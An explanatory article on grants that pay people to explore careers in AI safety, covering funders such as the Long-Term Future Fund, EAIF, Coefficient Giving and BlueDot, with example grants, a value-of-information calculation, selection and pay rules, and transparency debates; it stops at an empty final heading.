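# Career exploration grants for people deciding what AI safety work to do

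## What these grants are and who has paid for them

A career exploration grant pays a person's living costs for a limited period, usually a few months, while they test or compare career directions. The recipient does not owe the funder a fixed product at the end. Several funders have made such grants to people who want to work on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm) but do not yet know which part of the field suits them. In January 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made many small grants to individuals, awarded Peter Ruschhaupt $20,000 to spend three months exploring careers in AI governance, the part of the field that deals with law, public policy and the conduct of AI companies. He planned to learn, network and write articles summarising current work on the subject. *April 2023*, the fund's payout report (Bergal,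 Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the award among 327 that the fund paid out over sixteen months.

The money comes largely from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists are especially concerned about catastrophes from which humanity might never recover, and they usually rank advanced AI and engineered pandemics among the greatest risks. The same funders therefore also pay for people to explore careers in biosecurity, the work of preventing pandemics and biological attacks.

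### How they differ from other grants to individuals

An upskilling grant pays someone to learn skills for a direction they have already chosen. In November 2022 the LTFF gave Chu Chen $96,000 for a year of upskilling in technical alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Ruschhaupt's grant, by contrast, was meant to inform the choice of a field.

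A research stipend pays someone to work on a stated question. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, received $180,000 from the LTFF in September 2022 for a year's research on applications of "natural abstraction", the idea that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts. Degree funding is for a university course, which has its own supervisors, timetable and qualification. One anonymous applicant received $63,259 towards a PhD on safe and trusted AI.

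Fellowships are the most similar form of support. Fellows may be just as undecided as exploration grantees, but they join a programme designed by someone else, usually with a mentor and a group of peers. SERI MATS, which received $316,000 from the LTFF in June 2022, paired newcomers with established alignment researchers for eight weeks. Exploration grantees have to draw up a plan on their own and find people willing to comment on it.

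A grant described as "exploratory" may pay for commissioned research rather than career exploration. Linchuan Zhang, an LTFF fund manager (one of the people who assess applications and vote on them), used the word for a grant to Solomon Sia, who was to consult experts on how the United States could better regulate prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Sia was exploring a policy question and agreed to supply a written report as a deliverable, which makes the grant ordinary commissioned research.

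### Where the boundary blurs

Few grants fit the definition exactly. The examples below come from the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community and its members.

| Recipient | Fund | Date | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Clarke | LTFF | August 2022 | $26,077 | not given | Career exploration and a related alignment project |
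| Daniel O'Connell | LTFF | December 2022 | $54,250 | not given | Investigating options in AI alignment |
| Peter Ruschhaupt | LTFF | January 2023 | $20,000 | 3 months | Exploring AI governance careers; articles |
| Matthew MacInnes | LTFF | March 2023 | $9,000 | 8 months | Testing fit for social science research on AI governance |
| Bart Bussmann | LTFF | Second quarter of 2023 | $8,800 | 2 months | Testing suitability for alignment research; finding a research direction |
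| Zachary Thomas | EAIF | Second quarter of 2023 | $13,200 | 6 months | Choosing between research, policy and entrepreneurship |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | EAIF | Third quarter of 2023 | $28,150 | 6 months | Career exploration, mainly in alignment research and field building |
| Anonymous doctor | EAIF | Third quarter of 2023 | about $16,000 | about 3 months | Founding or joining an organisation, probably in biosecurity |

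Thomas's grant is the clearest example of a career exploration grant. It was meant to help an early-career professional make a better-informed choice among three quite different paths, then prepare strong applications for the next step. MacInnes's grant is a borderline case. It covered eight months of testing fit for one kind of research while preparing a proposal for an MPhil (a British research master's degree). This is narrow exploration, and a reader could fairly call it preparation for a degree.

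Clarke had a project attached and Ruschhaupt had articles to write, so the grants differ in how far they lack a fixed deliverable. The public description of Ruschhaupt's grant doesn't specify the number of articles or their topics. If Ruschhaupt had found within three months that AI governance was the wrong field, the grant would have served its purpose even with the articles unfinished. Sia's grant would not have served its purpose if the report had been left unfinished. O'Connell's grant, the largest in the table, is the hardest to judge because its entire public description is "Investigate AI alignment options". O'Connell and the fund may have privately agreed on something more definite.

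The grants vary in size as well as purpose. Those of known length range from about $1,100 a month for MacInnes to about $6,700 a month for Ruschhaupt. Some of the difference may reflect part-time work or the cost of living.

Exploration was a small part of the LTFF's grantmaking. In its list of grants for January 2022 to April 2023, about a dozen descriptions mention exploring options or testing fit, while thirty or more mention upskilling or study. Both counts are rough, because many grants mixed the two and because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. The fund did not clearly separate exploration from upskilling. In a note its lawyers requested, it explained that it paid people to research subjects such as AI alignment so that they would become more knowledgeable or might change career. By that description, even an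 upskilling grant could lead to a decision about what to do next.

### The three main funders

The LTFF began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, which collects donations and has specialist managers distribute them. It started making grants of this kind in 2019. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports that by the time the LTFF closed, it had made more than 820 grants of all kinds, worth just under $35 million. About two-fifths of those grants were made in the sixteen months that Bergal and colleagues describe, and most of the examples here come from the same period. That period was atypical because money for longtermist projects became scarcer towards the end of 2022, and the fund raised its standard in response. The new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year.

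The EAIF, formerly the Effective Altruism Meta Fund, aims to give projects that apply effective altruist principles better access to talent, capital and knowledge (EA Funds, *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*). Helping a capable person choose a career counts as improving the supply of talent. The fund told a prospective applicant that it was "very open" to paying for career transitions, though it held degrees to a higher standard because they last longer and other scholarships exist for them. Max Daniel, who chaired the fund and investigated Thomas's application, remarked in *June 2023* (Barnes, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) that the EAIF had made several similar grants.

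The EAIF later put such awards in a category called "Individual Funding", which Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) define in *March 2024* as funding for people building career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that help later on) or looking into ways of having an impact. They give a period of career exploration as an example. Their breakdown of the fund's spending has no line for the category, so it doesn't show how much went to it. They also announced a tentative shift towards work that serves effective altruism as a whole, with less money for infrastructure in any single cause, which may leave less room for someone deciding only where to fit within AI safety.

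Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a far larger grantmaker. In 2020 it started a programme of early-career funding, mainly for graduate study. It later opened the programme to people at any career stage and renamed it career development and transition funding (CDTF). At the same time it widened the published list of things it would pay for, many of which it said it had already been funding. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* now lists graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, postdoctoral posts, professional certificates, online courses and "career transition and exploration periods". Applicants may live in any country, and their plans should relate to global catastrophic risks or to the long-term future in some other way.

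Coefficient Giving describes some imaginary applicants to show who the grants are for. One is a former senior machine learning engineer at an AI company who wants six months of independent study and career exploration to learn about the options for reducing AI risk. Another is an experienced management consultant who wants three months to look for ways to use consulting skills on catastrophic risks, and to apply for jobs. Neither has to specify the kind of work they will end up doing. A third is a recent physics PhD who wants six months for a self-guided curriculum and projects in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). This applicant has already chosen a field, so the grant would be for upskilling rather than exploration.

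Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives the programme's total as $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of the money Coefficient Giving directs. The total covers every use of the programme, and when Open Philanthropy widened the list of uses, it expected graduate study to keep taking a large share of the grants. Exploration's share is therefore unknown and may be small.

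These three funders were not fully independent of one another. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, and in 2023 it offered to give two dollars for every dollar that smaller donors gave to the LTFF or the EAIF, up to a limit. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, and Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, both worked for Open Philanthropy. During 2023 both funds set out to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, their largest backer, and Bergal and Daniel stepped down as chairs. However, the funders judged applications separately, and Bergal warned applicants not to treat an LTFF decision as a sign of what Open Philanthropy would decide.

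### What changed in 2026

On 11 August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing it. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gives the reasons as the fund's outgoing lead saw them. In 2017 hardly anyone else made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 other grantmakers had high-volume programmes, including some for career transitions. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. The LTFF had always relied on managers who did most of their work elsewhere, and the lead doubted that full-time grantmakers would gain the deep knowledge of a field needed to spot neglected ideas.

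The remaining reason is directly relevant to exploration grants. The LTFF operated within a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the outgoing lead found that some of the most exciting grants, including grants to individuals rather than organisations, also created legal complications for the charity. The lead thought the charity's caution was reasonable, but did not want to keep choosing grants to suit it.

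As part of closing the fund, the managers set aside about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. Much of that was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together and individuals can apply. The final round of grants was planned for late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).

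The remaining quarter, about $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, a successor at EA Funds with a new full-time team under Lowe Lundin. It backs early-stage work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, with a smaller share for subjects such as possible AI sentience. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a usual grant range of $10,000 to $150,000 and includes individuals among eligible applicants.

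It is doubtful that someone who is still exploring would get a grant. The fund's description covers people with a new project and the training of researchers and practitioners, but it does not mention career exploration. Lundin argues that AI safety already has plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, but lacks organisations to employ them. By that reasoning, an application like Clarke's, which has a project attached, stands a better chance than one like Thomas's. The rules don't exclude applications like Thomas's, though, and the fund is too new to have a record showing how they fare. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the fund in early 2027 (*Effective Altruism Funds*).

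Of the original three funders' programmes, CDTF is now the one that most plainly invites people who have yet to choose. It also changed in May 2026, when Coefficient Giving announced that "for the next several weeks" it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, a British organisation best known for its AI safety courses, but would still make the final decisions itself. It set no end date. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* still listed the programme as open in November 2026, with no reference to BlueDot, so the joint evaluation has probably ended, though Coefficient Giving does not confirm this there.

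BlueDot has meanwhile become a substantial funder. By November 2026 it had awarded $5.3 million in 84 career transition grants, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*. It accepts applicants who do not yet know exactly how they could contribute, but on stricter terms than the older funds.

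## Why a funder would pay someone who has not yet decided

A funder that pays for career exploration is paying for a decision, and has to believe that some months of free time will improve that decision enough to justify the cost. With a research project, the funder can later judge the quality of the research. LTFF fund managers published their reasons for many individual grants. Some of these write-ups are only a few sentences long, but they are the best record of what persuaded the managers.

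### Time to think for people already in the field

Peter Hartree had worked for several years at 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers with social impact, and wanted to explore a wider change of direction. In 2021 the LTFF recommended a grant of $60,000, paid by a private donor, for six months of independent study and a few "special projects". Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who assessed the application, gives his reasons in *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues). Hartree had excellent references from colleagues, and Habryka generally favoured people at effective altruist organisations occasionally reconsidering their direction, with financial support while they did so. He added that salaries at most of these organisations made it hard to build up runway, the time a person can live without earning.

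Evan Hubinger, another LTFF fund manager, made a similar argument for funding JJ Hepburn, who gave one-to-one support to people trying to enter AI safety research. The future of Hepburn's organisation, AI Safety Support, was uncertain, and he expected to need a day job without a grant, which Hubinger would have been sorry to see. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) describes a six-month grant of $25,000 that let Hepburn continue this work while he considered what to do next. Hubinger thought Hepburn was motivated and competent. Hubinger had no firm opinion about what Hepburn should do, though he thought operations roles would also suit him, and he wanted "to give him time to figure that out for himself".

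Hepburn's grant is easier to defend than Hartree's because Hepburn continued to provide one-to-one support throughout. If Hepburn had been no closer to a decision after six months, the LTFF would still have paid for half a year of work that Hubinger valued. Hartree's special projects may also have been worth funding regardless of the decision, but Habryka did not say what they were.

### The early bets on people

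Two years earlier, Habryka had explained more fully why runway matters. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, and was looking for work as a researcher. She proposed independent research on AI forecasting and strategy, but told the fund that her focus would depend on which senior researchers she worked with. Because McCaslin had spent several years among people working on existential risk, Habryka thought she could find the right place more cheaply than an equally skilled outsider, who would need years to understand the community and earn its trust. He also argued that a researcher who leaves a badly paid job without savings soon has to put short-term income ahead of learning and trying out at several organisations. He had read only a little of McCaslin's research,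 and wrote that it was not his reason for recommending the grant.

Lauren Lee's application, in the same round, was closer to pure exploration. She had taught for two years at the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and had burned out before leaving. She asked for $20,000 to spend a year thinking about rationality and testing new projects. Habryka hoped that she would recover, write up her ideas and perhaps find a niche. The charity that hosted the fund declined to pay, so a private donor funded her instead. Habryka thought higher salaries would be a better answer to burnout, because staff could then save for such setbacks, but he saw no easy way to raise them. On this view, an exploration grant partly makes up for earlier low pay.

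Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study AI techniques and AI safety before starting a PhD in machine learning. The stated purpose was upskilling, but Habryka's reasoning was about where Lummis's career might lead. He believed that people on a conventional academic path could easily drift into making AI systems more capable, which he generally thought harmful, and that time to study and reflect would let them consider the implications for safety first. He was less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended in the round, and he accepted less thorough vetting partly because it was the smallest.

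Alex Zhu, another fund manager, recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019). Lynn planned to spend a year improving at subjects as varied as programming, theoretical neuroscience and game theory, while getting to know people who worked on existential risk. Zhu did not know which projects Lynn would take up, but considered Lynn smart, productive and altruistic, and expected the year to do more good than finishing an undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. The recommendation relied heavily on Zhu's opinion of Lynn, who was living with him at the time. Zhu disclosed this and added a second opinion from Habryka, who cited Lynn's results in mathematical olympiads and work on summer programmes for school students.

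In each of these cases the fund manager was funding a person, and the expected benefit was a better decision about what that person should do. Habryka arranged one grant to keep such a decision open. John Salvatier, a researcher studying how experts pass on their skills, had asked for money to hire Connor Flexman as a collaborator. A salary from Salvatier would have tied the money to one project, so Habryka recommended paying Flexman $20,000 directly. Flexman could then move to other research if the collaboration proved less productive than expected.

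### What a better decision is worth

These write-ups argue in words and put no number on the decision. Decision theory has a standard measure for it, the value of information, which is how much better a choice is expected to turn out because the person learned something before making it:

Value of information = E[max over options of E(V | what was learned)] − max over options of E(V)

V is the value of the person's future work, E is an average weighted by probability, and "max" means taking the option with the highest average. The term after the minus sign is the value the person can expect if they choose now. The term before it is the value they can expect if they learn something first and then choose the best option given what they learned, averaged over everything they might learn.

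In an example with invented figures, someone can go into policy work, which is certain to be worth 4 units a year, or research, which is worth 10 units a year if it suits them and 1 if it doesn't. The probability that research suits them is 0.3. Research is therefore worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 units a year on average, so a person who has to choose now picks policy.

With a perfect test, they would go into research if it suits them and into policy if it does not. The expected value would be 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so the information would be worth 1.8 units a year.

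Real tests make mistakes, so suppose that six months of trying out research gives an encouraging result to 70% of the people it suits and 20% of the people it does not. The probability of an encouraging result is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35, and research suits 60% of the people who get one. After an encouraging result, research is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, compared with 4 for policy. After a discouraging result, the chance that research suits the person falls to about 14%. Research is then worth only about 2.2, so policy is the better choice. The expected value with this test is 0.35 × 6.4 + 0.65 × 4 = 4.84, a gain of 0.84 units a year over choosing at once.

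The test also has a cost. Six months away from policy work means 2 units of forgone work, which the better decision repays after about 2.4 years, before counting the money. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Gain per year | Time to repay the forgone work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 2.4 years |
| The test takes two months and is just as accurate | 0.84 | 0.8 years |
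| The test detects good fit only 50% of the time, with 40% false positives | 0.06 | 33 years |
| The chance that research suits the person is 10% | 0 | Never |

People who are already fairly sure gain nothing from exploring, because no likely result would change their minds. Someone who gives research a 10% chance of suiting them should still choose policy after an encouraging result. Exploring with this test helps only if that chance is between 12.5% and about 57%. Above that range, they should choose research even after a discouraging result.

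A weak test is nearly as useless. Several months of general reading without feedback on the person's work may be no better than the weak test in the table. Funders now ask about this directly. BlueDot Impact expects undecided applicants to have "a serious hypothesis", a way to test it, and a plan that produces useful work or information even if the original path fails. Coefficient Giving accepts that a plan may be unlikely to work out, but looks for evidence that the applicant has thought about it critically and in reasonable detail.

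The case for a grant can also fail if the person will not stay in the field for long. Someone who will spend only two more years in the field gains 1.68 units and gives up 2. Over a twenty-year career, the same person would come out almost 15 units ahead. Fund managers had the long career in mind. In the Long-Term Future Fund's public question session (2020), a reply to a question put to Asya Bergal described paying a smart person to test their fit for AI safety as a very good use of money. If the person turned out to be good, the fund would in some sense have paid for a lifetime of research. The reply added that the bar for such a grant was therefore lower than for research proposals from people the manager already knew.

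This gives the grant too much credit. Someone else has to fund the rest of that career, and the person might have discovered the same talent later without help. If the policy worker in the example would have discovered this after five years anyway, the grant improves only those five years, and the net gain is about 2 units.

Employers can also learn about an applicant from the work a grant funds. In the same session Adam Gleave, another fund manager, argued that employers are rightly cautious about applicants who might be excellent but might not, because firing people harms morale and internships take a lot of supervision. A period of funded independent work gives such an applicant a portfolio, and Gleave thought it could "derisk" them. The grant may lead to a job that the person already wanted but could not get.

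### Exploring in a job instead

The example compares six months of full-time exploration with no exploration at all, but most people can do something in between, such as reading in the evenings, taking on a small project or talking to people who do the work. Suppose this spare-time exploration is a weaker test, which detects good fit 60% of the time and gives a false positive 30% of the time, but takes no working hours. That test is worth 0.45 units a year. Leaving work to run the better test adds only 0.39 units a year, so it now takes just over five years to make up the 2 units of forgone work.

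Some funders have paid for part-time arrangements. Coefficient Giving supported Robi Rahman, who had trained as a chemical engineer, through four months of part-time study and internships during a master's degree in data science. Hubinger approved $20,000 to help David Reber, a PhD student at Columbia University, free up time to read about AI safety and find mentors. According to Bergal and colleagues, Hubinger would not pay to release Reber from teaching, because he thought the teaching was probably valuable at that stage of Reber's career and was unsure how good Reber's research was.

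BlueDot, by contrast, does not allow its career transition grantees to hold even a part-time job. One argument for this is that some tests need whole weeks, such as an unpaid internship or a research project long enough to run into difficulties. Exploring after hours was also a poor option for Lee, who was recovering from the strain of a job.

A job in the field may be a better test than any of these. In April 2023 the LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 to continue independent research in interpretability. Thomas Larsen, the fund manager who assessed the grant, encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations as well. Bergal and colleagues quote his view that "working at an org is generally more productive than independent research". He recommended the grant because such jobs were so competitive that Bloom would probably not get one. Bloom had already chosen a direction. The case for a job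 over independent research is even stronger for someone who has not, because a beginner has more need of colleagues who can tell good work from bad.

Gleave agreed with Larsen about organisations. He thought it hard to do great work independently, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some of his colleagues were more willing to fund independent work because they worried about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities. Both sides were experienced but relied largely on their impressions, and one manager asked for research to help settle the disagreement.

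The strongest reply is that jobs are scarce. Gleave estimated in 2020 that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30% a year while still mentoring new staff properly. His median guess was that this growth would overtake the supply of newcomers within three to seven years, and he expected grants to individuals to become a smaller share of the fund's work as that happened. Six years later, Lowe Lundin still thought the field had too few organisations to employ people.

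The shortage of jobs also makes exploration less valuable. If half the people who choose research in the example cannot find a job and return to policy, the gain from the original test falls to 0.42 units a year, and it takes nearly five years to make up for the forgone work. A funder who uses the shortage to justify exploration therefore has to explain where the explorers will work afterwards.

As a test, a job teaches a person much more about one kind of work than about the alternatives. Zachary Thomas, who had three paths to choose from, would have needed three jobs to compare them in the same depth. But for someone who is mainly unsure about one option and can get a relevant job, taking it is usually the better test.

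### Whether the grant changes anything

A grant does little good if the person would have explored anyway, using savings or someone else's money. Hepburn expected to take a day job without the grant, which is the kind of alternative a funder hopes to find, although the funder had no evidence beyond Hepburn's own account. Bryce Cai, a startup co-founder who received a Coefficient Giving grant for three to six months of career transition, estimates having moved into AI safety several months earlier because of it. If the person in the example would have explored six months later without a grant, the grant gains them half a year of better-chosen work, or 0.42 units. They give up the 2 units of policy work in either case, so the funder only needs to decide whether 0.42 units are worth the money.

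Habryka's argument about low pay is a reply to the point about savings, but it applies to only some applicants. It fits Hartree, McCaslin and Lee, who came from organisations in the field. It is much weaker for the former senior machine learning engineer whom Coefficient Giving offers as a model applicant, since AI companies pay well. That engineer may still hesitate to spend their own money on an uncertain career change. A funder can accept that risk more easily, because it makes many grants and does not need each one to succeed.

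Coefficient Giving's rules address funding from other sources more directly than personal savings. It wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down promising applicants who have secured equivalent support elsewhere, though it will still consider people whose existing funding has significant restrictions. BlueDot sets a lower bar. Applicants can qualify even if they could make the transition without a grant, as long as the money would let them start sooner, work full-time, take a more ambitious path or gather stronger evidence before deciding.

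The objection is stronger now than when the LTFF made its early grants. In the 2020 session, Habryka said that without the LTFF there would be "a pretty big hole" in funding for individuals who wanted to enter new fields. Since then, other funders have set up the programmes mentioned in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. If one of these funders would have supported the same applicant, a grant mainly frees that funder's money for someone else, and the benefit depends on how good that funder's next applicant is.

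## How applicants are chosen, paid and held to account

Applying to Coefficient Giving's CDTF does not take long. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a half-page budget, a CV, academic transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Coefficient Giving aims to reply within six weeks, and sometimes consults outside advisers or holds a short video interview first. It has no quota for grants.

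Coefficient Giving is most interested in people who have engaged deeply with catastrophic risks and have the skills to make a substantial contribution. So the engineer has to explain how each path might reduce the risk from AI and how the grant would help them choose. Staff accept that the plan may well fail, but may turn the engineer down if equivalent money is available elsewhere.

At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one fund manager investigated each application and scored it between −5 and +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The fund explained in August 2023 that managers scored precisely only when an application was close to the threshold. They also leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very keen and the others were neutral, because they expected to find more of the rare big successes by following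 individual enthusiasm than by relying on consensus. This may have helped applicants who had impressed one manager but had little finished work to show.

### Acceptance rates and the moving bar

The LTFF accepted 37.4% of all applications from January 2022 to April 2023, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (applications that managers turned down without a full assessment), according to Bergal and colleagues. From May 2023 to March 2024, it accepted 159 of 825 applications (19.3%), or 23.7% excluding desk rejections, according to the fund's next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

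The fall came from managers turning down far more of the applications they assessed in full. Desk rejections dropped from about a quarter of all applications to less than a fifth. Managers had less money to give, and monthly applications had risen from 35 in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023. The rates cover every kind of LTFF grant, so the engineer's chances could have been quite different. Rates also varied between funds. Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues reported that the EAIF accepted 71% of applications from May to August 2021, leaving out desk rejections and withdrawals.

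The LTFF's threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. To show donors what these numbers meant, Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, blended real applications into fictional ones and sorted them by score. In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published a second set, consisting of cases it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Several of the fictional applicants wanted to change or explore careers:

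| Fictional applicant | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physics PhD student moving into AI safety | $7,500 for 4 months | Above the August 2023 bar |
| Former research manager with a strain injury, exploring independent research | $32,000 for 4 months | Above the August 2023 bar |
| Able recent graduate who wants to read and work out which risks are most pressing | not given | Just above the early 2022 bar, a bit below the early 2023 bar |
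| Computer science PhD whose earlier upskilling grant led to little, changing research area | $85,000 for 1 year | Above the early 2022 bar, below the early 2023 bar |
| Software engineer with seven years' experience, moving into technical AI safety | $50,000 for 6 months | Just below the November 2023 bar |
| Graduate with under three years' experience, exploring AI governance in Washington | $40,000 for 6 months | Just below the November 2023 bar |

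Recent graduates are the closest to pure explorers. Zhang described the typical one as someone from a leading university with some evidence of interest and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. The LTFF would probably have funded that applicant in early 2022 and refused the same person a year later. Exploration grants were often marginal, so they were among the first to be cut when money ran short.

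Price may have mattered too. The physics student asked for less than $2,000 a month and the software engineer for more than $8,000. But the examples leave out much of what managers knew about each applicant, so we can't tell from them how much price counted. None of the nine borderline cases in a later list from the Long-Term Future Fund is a plain career transition. Most are research projects by people with publications or other results. Nine cases are too few to prove that the fund had lost interest in undecided applicants.

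### Applicants the managers did not know

When an application contains no finished work, a manager has to judge the applicant, which is easier if the manager or a trusted colleague already knows them. The advantage this gives to people with connections was one of the main complaints about the LTFF's April 2019 round, in which the fund chose 23 grants from almost 100 applications. Habryka admitted that he had passed over some good plans because he did not have time to assess the applicants. One reader replied that getting a grant should not depend heavily on living near a grantmaker or otherwise knowing one. Another thought that EA Funds should not appoint managers who were too busy to vet strangers.

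Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the fourteen grantees he wrote about, and that he relied on referrals and public writing as well as personal contact. He estimated that vetting a stranger properly took at least five extra hours, and often ten, and he expected grants made without that work to do more harm than good on average. His answer is reasonable for a fund run by volunteers with other jobs, but the approach still puts outsiders, including many career changers, at a disadvantage.

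BlueDot Impact deals with the problem by asking applicants for evidence of recent action, such as research, writing or professional achievements. It may also review a work sample, contact a reference or hold an interview. Applicants do not need a background in AI safety. The engineer could submit a strong software project, though that would reveal little about their aptitude for policy work.

### How much a grantee receives

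If the LTFF had accepted the engineer, the manager would have estimated what they could earn for similar work in industry where they planned to live, and taken about 70% of that. For an industry salary of $150,000, this comes to $105,000 a year, or $52,500 for six months. Parikh, in an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues, calls the 70% figure a common rule of thumb, especially for new and unproven grantees. The manager approved requests for roughly the calculated amount and could adjust others, but was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The fund's chair and the head of EA Funds then reviewed the figure.

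The rule was meant to let people move into useful work without a huge sacrifice, since many could have earned far more in technology or finance. It was also meant to save money and deter "grifters", by which Habryka meant people attracted by the light supervision and the chance of being paid without making much visible progress.

The sacrifice is larger than 30%, because grantees have no employer to provide benefits. Habryka thought self-employed people should receive 20 to 40% more than employees to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. If the engineer pays those costs out of the $52,500, the grant is worth about as much as a salary of $37,500 to $43,750, or 50 to 58% of what the engineer would have earned in the same six months.

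The rule works well as a deterrent for someone giving up a real salary, but less well for an applicant with no comparable job, because 70% of an estimated industry salary may be more than that person could earn anywhere else. The estimate is also hard to make for an explorer, because "similar work" could mean a machine learning job or a junior post at a think tank, which pay very differently.

Asking for less did not guarantee a grant. The fictional software engineer in the November 2023 examples wanted only half of his previous salary and still fell short. A reader who asked whether the LTFF ever offered such people a smaller grant was told that it did so fairly regularly, but that applicants often found a 20% cut unattractive given their other options. Habryka became less sure of the rule after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective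 altruist causes. He thought it plausible that the fund should pay much less and accept losing some talented people.

### The charity-law problem

EA Funds operated within a charity, so its grants had to benefit the public. A published paper or a training course does so fairly directly, but six months of thinking about a career benefits the grantee first, and the public only if the grantee later does something useful.

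Hartree's grant ran into this problem in 2021. Fund managers referred it to a private donor because, Bergal and colleagues wrote, "independent study" is "sometimes hard to prove public benefit for". In the same round they referred a $50,000 grant for Wentworth's general research to a private donor, since such open-ended work might have fallen outside what a charity could fund. Wentworth was an established researcher, which suggests that the problem was the lack of a defined purpose rather than doubt about the person. The managers intended to make similar grants through EA Funds in future.

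The April 2023 report included a note, requested by the fund's lawyers, that justified upskilling grants. According to the note, one of the fund's charitable purposes was to encourage qualified and thoughtful people to think about global catastrophic risks and find solutions to them. Paying someone to study AI alignment served that purpose directly, even before they had produced anything or changed jobs. The lawyers also asked the fund to publish its eligibility criteria, which required evidence of relevant skills and, for career support, a strong interest in a priority area such as biosecurity or AI risk.

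The engineer's plan fits this reasoning fairly well, because comparing research with policy involves studying the risks. A sabbatical to consider whether to leave the field would be harder to defend. The legal difficulty persisted and contributed to the decision to close the LTFF in 2026.

### What the public gets to know

Exploration grantees don't have to produce anything, so outsiders can learn what the money paid for only from what the funder and the grantee choose to publish. In April 2019 the LTFF published long explanations by Habryka, which attracted more than 180 comments, some of them harsh. Some critics thought that a person recovering from burnout, like Lee, deserved support, but not from a fund for the long-term future. Others suspected managers of making grants to their friends. One reader counted four grants, worth $138,000 in total, that several people still had doubts about.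 The same reader singled out as useful a suggestion that the fund check back with its grantees later and publish what it learned.

Another reader found parts of the discussion unhelpfully personal, and a third warned that ridicule would make future grantees less willing to have their cases discussed in public. In November 2021 EA Funds made public reports optional and told individuals that declining one would very rarely affect their chances. Asya Bergal explained that several people had not applied because they did not want a public report. They might, for example, be worried about future job prospects or want money for mental health support without everyone knowing. She thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

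Devon Fritz, a commenter, proposed as a compromise that the fund publish the type of grant but not the grantee's name. Bergal liked the idea, though she wanted grantees to be able to keep even the type private. Another commenter, Jay Quigley, feared that donations would disappear into "mysterious black holes". Parikh replied that EA Funds was mostly for donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement, and that it referred private grants to private funders. Robert Jones pointed out that Giving What We Can, which advises donors, was recommending funds like these to "most people", who could not judge the managers. Zhang conceded that there seemed to be a communication mismatch.

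Jones's objection is strong, and Parikh's assurance about private funders is hard to reconcile with the LTFF's later report of April 2023. In that report, 52 grantees had no public entry. They made up about one in six grantees and received roughly a ninth of the money. Bergal and colleagues count them as the fund's own grantees and mention only two referrals to other funders. Private donors may have paid for some of the 52, but Bergal and colleagues do not say so.

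The fund later moved closer to Fritz's compromise. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 13 grantees, who received $529,819 in total, had no public entry, and another 25, who received $790,251, were listed anonymously. One anonymous entry lists $14,000 for a "4-month career transition grant to upskill in organization-building and community-building". A donor can use this entry to judge the purpose of the grant, but not the choice of grantee.

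By then Zhang had turned slightly against anonymous grants. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity only because it can be annoying to have a public funding source. He found this understandable in each case but thought it was bad for the community's shared knowledge. Another fund manager disagreed.

Privacy is easier to justify for explorers than for most grantees. The engineer may not want an employer to learn about the plan before it is certain, or future employers to find a record of a field that did not work out. But an anonymous explorer, unlike an anonymous researcher who publishes a paper, may leave nothing for others to assess. Even the named entries are not independent accounts, because the LTFF showed its write-ups to grantees before publishing them, as Bergal and colleagues noted in their report on grants made through July 2021.

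Public reports also differ from reports to the funder. Gabriel Mukobi, who had an LTFF grant for a master's degree, sent the fund a progress report and did not need the whole sum because he graduated early. The fund's managers may therefore have known much more about their grantees than donors did.

### Closer supervision

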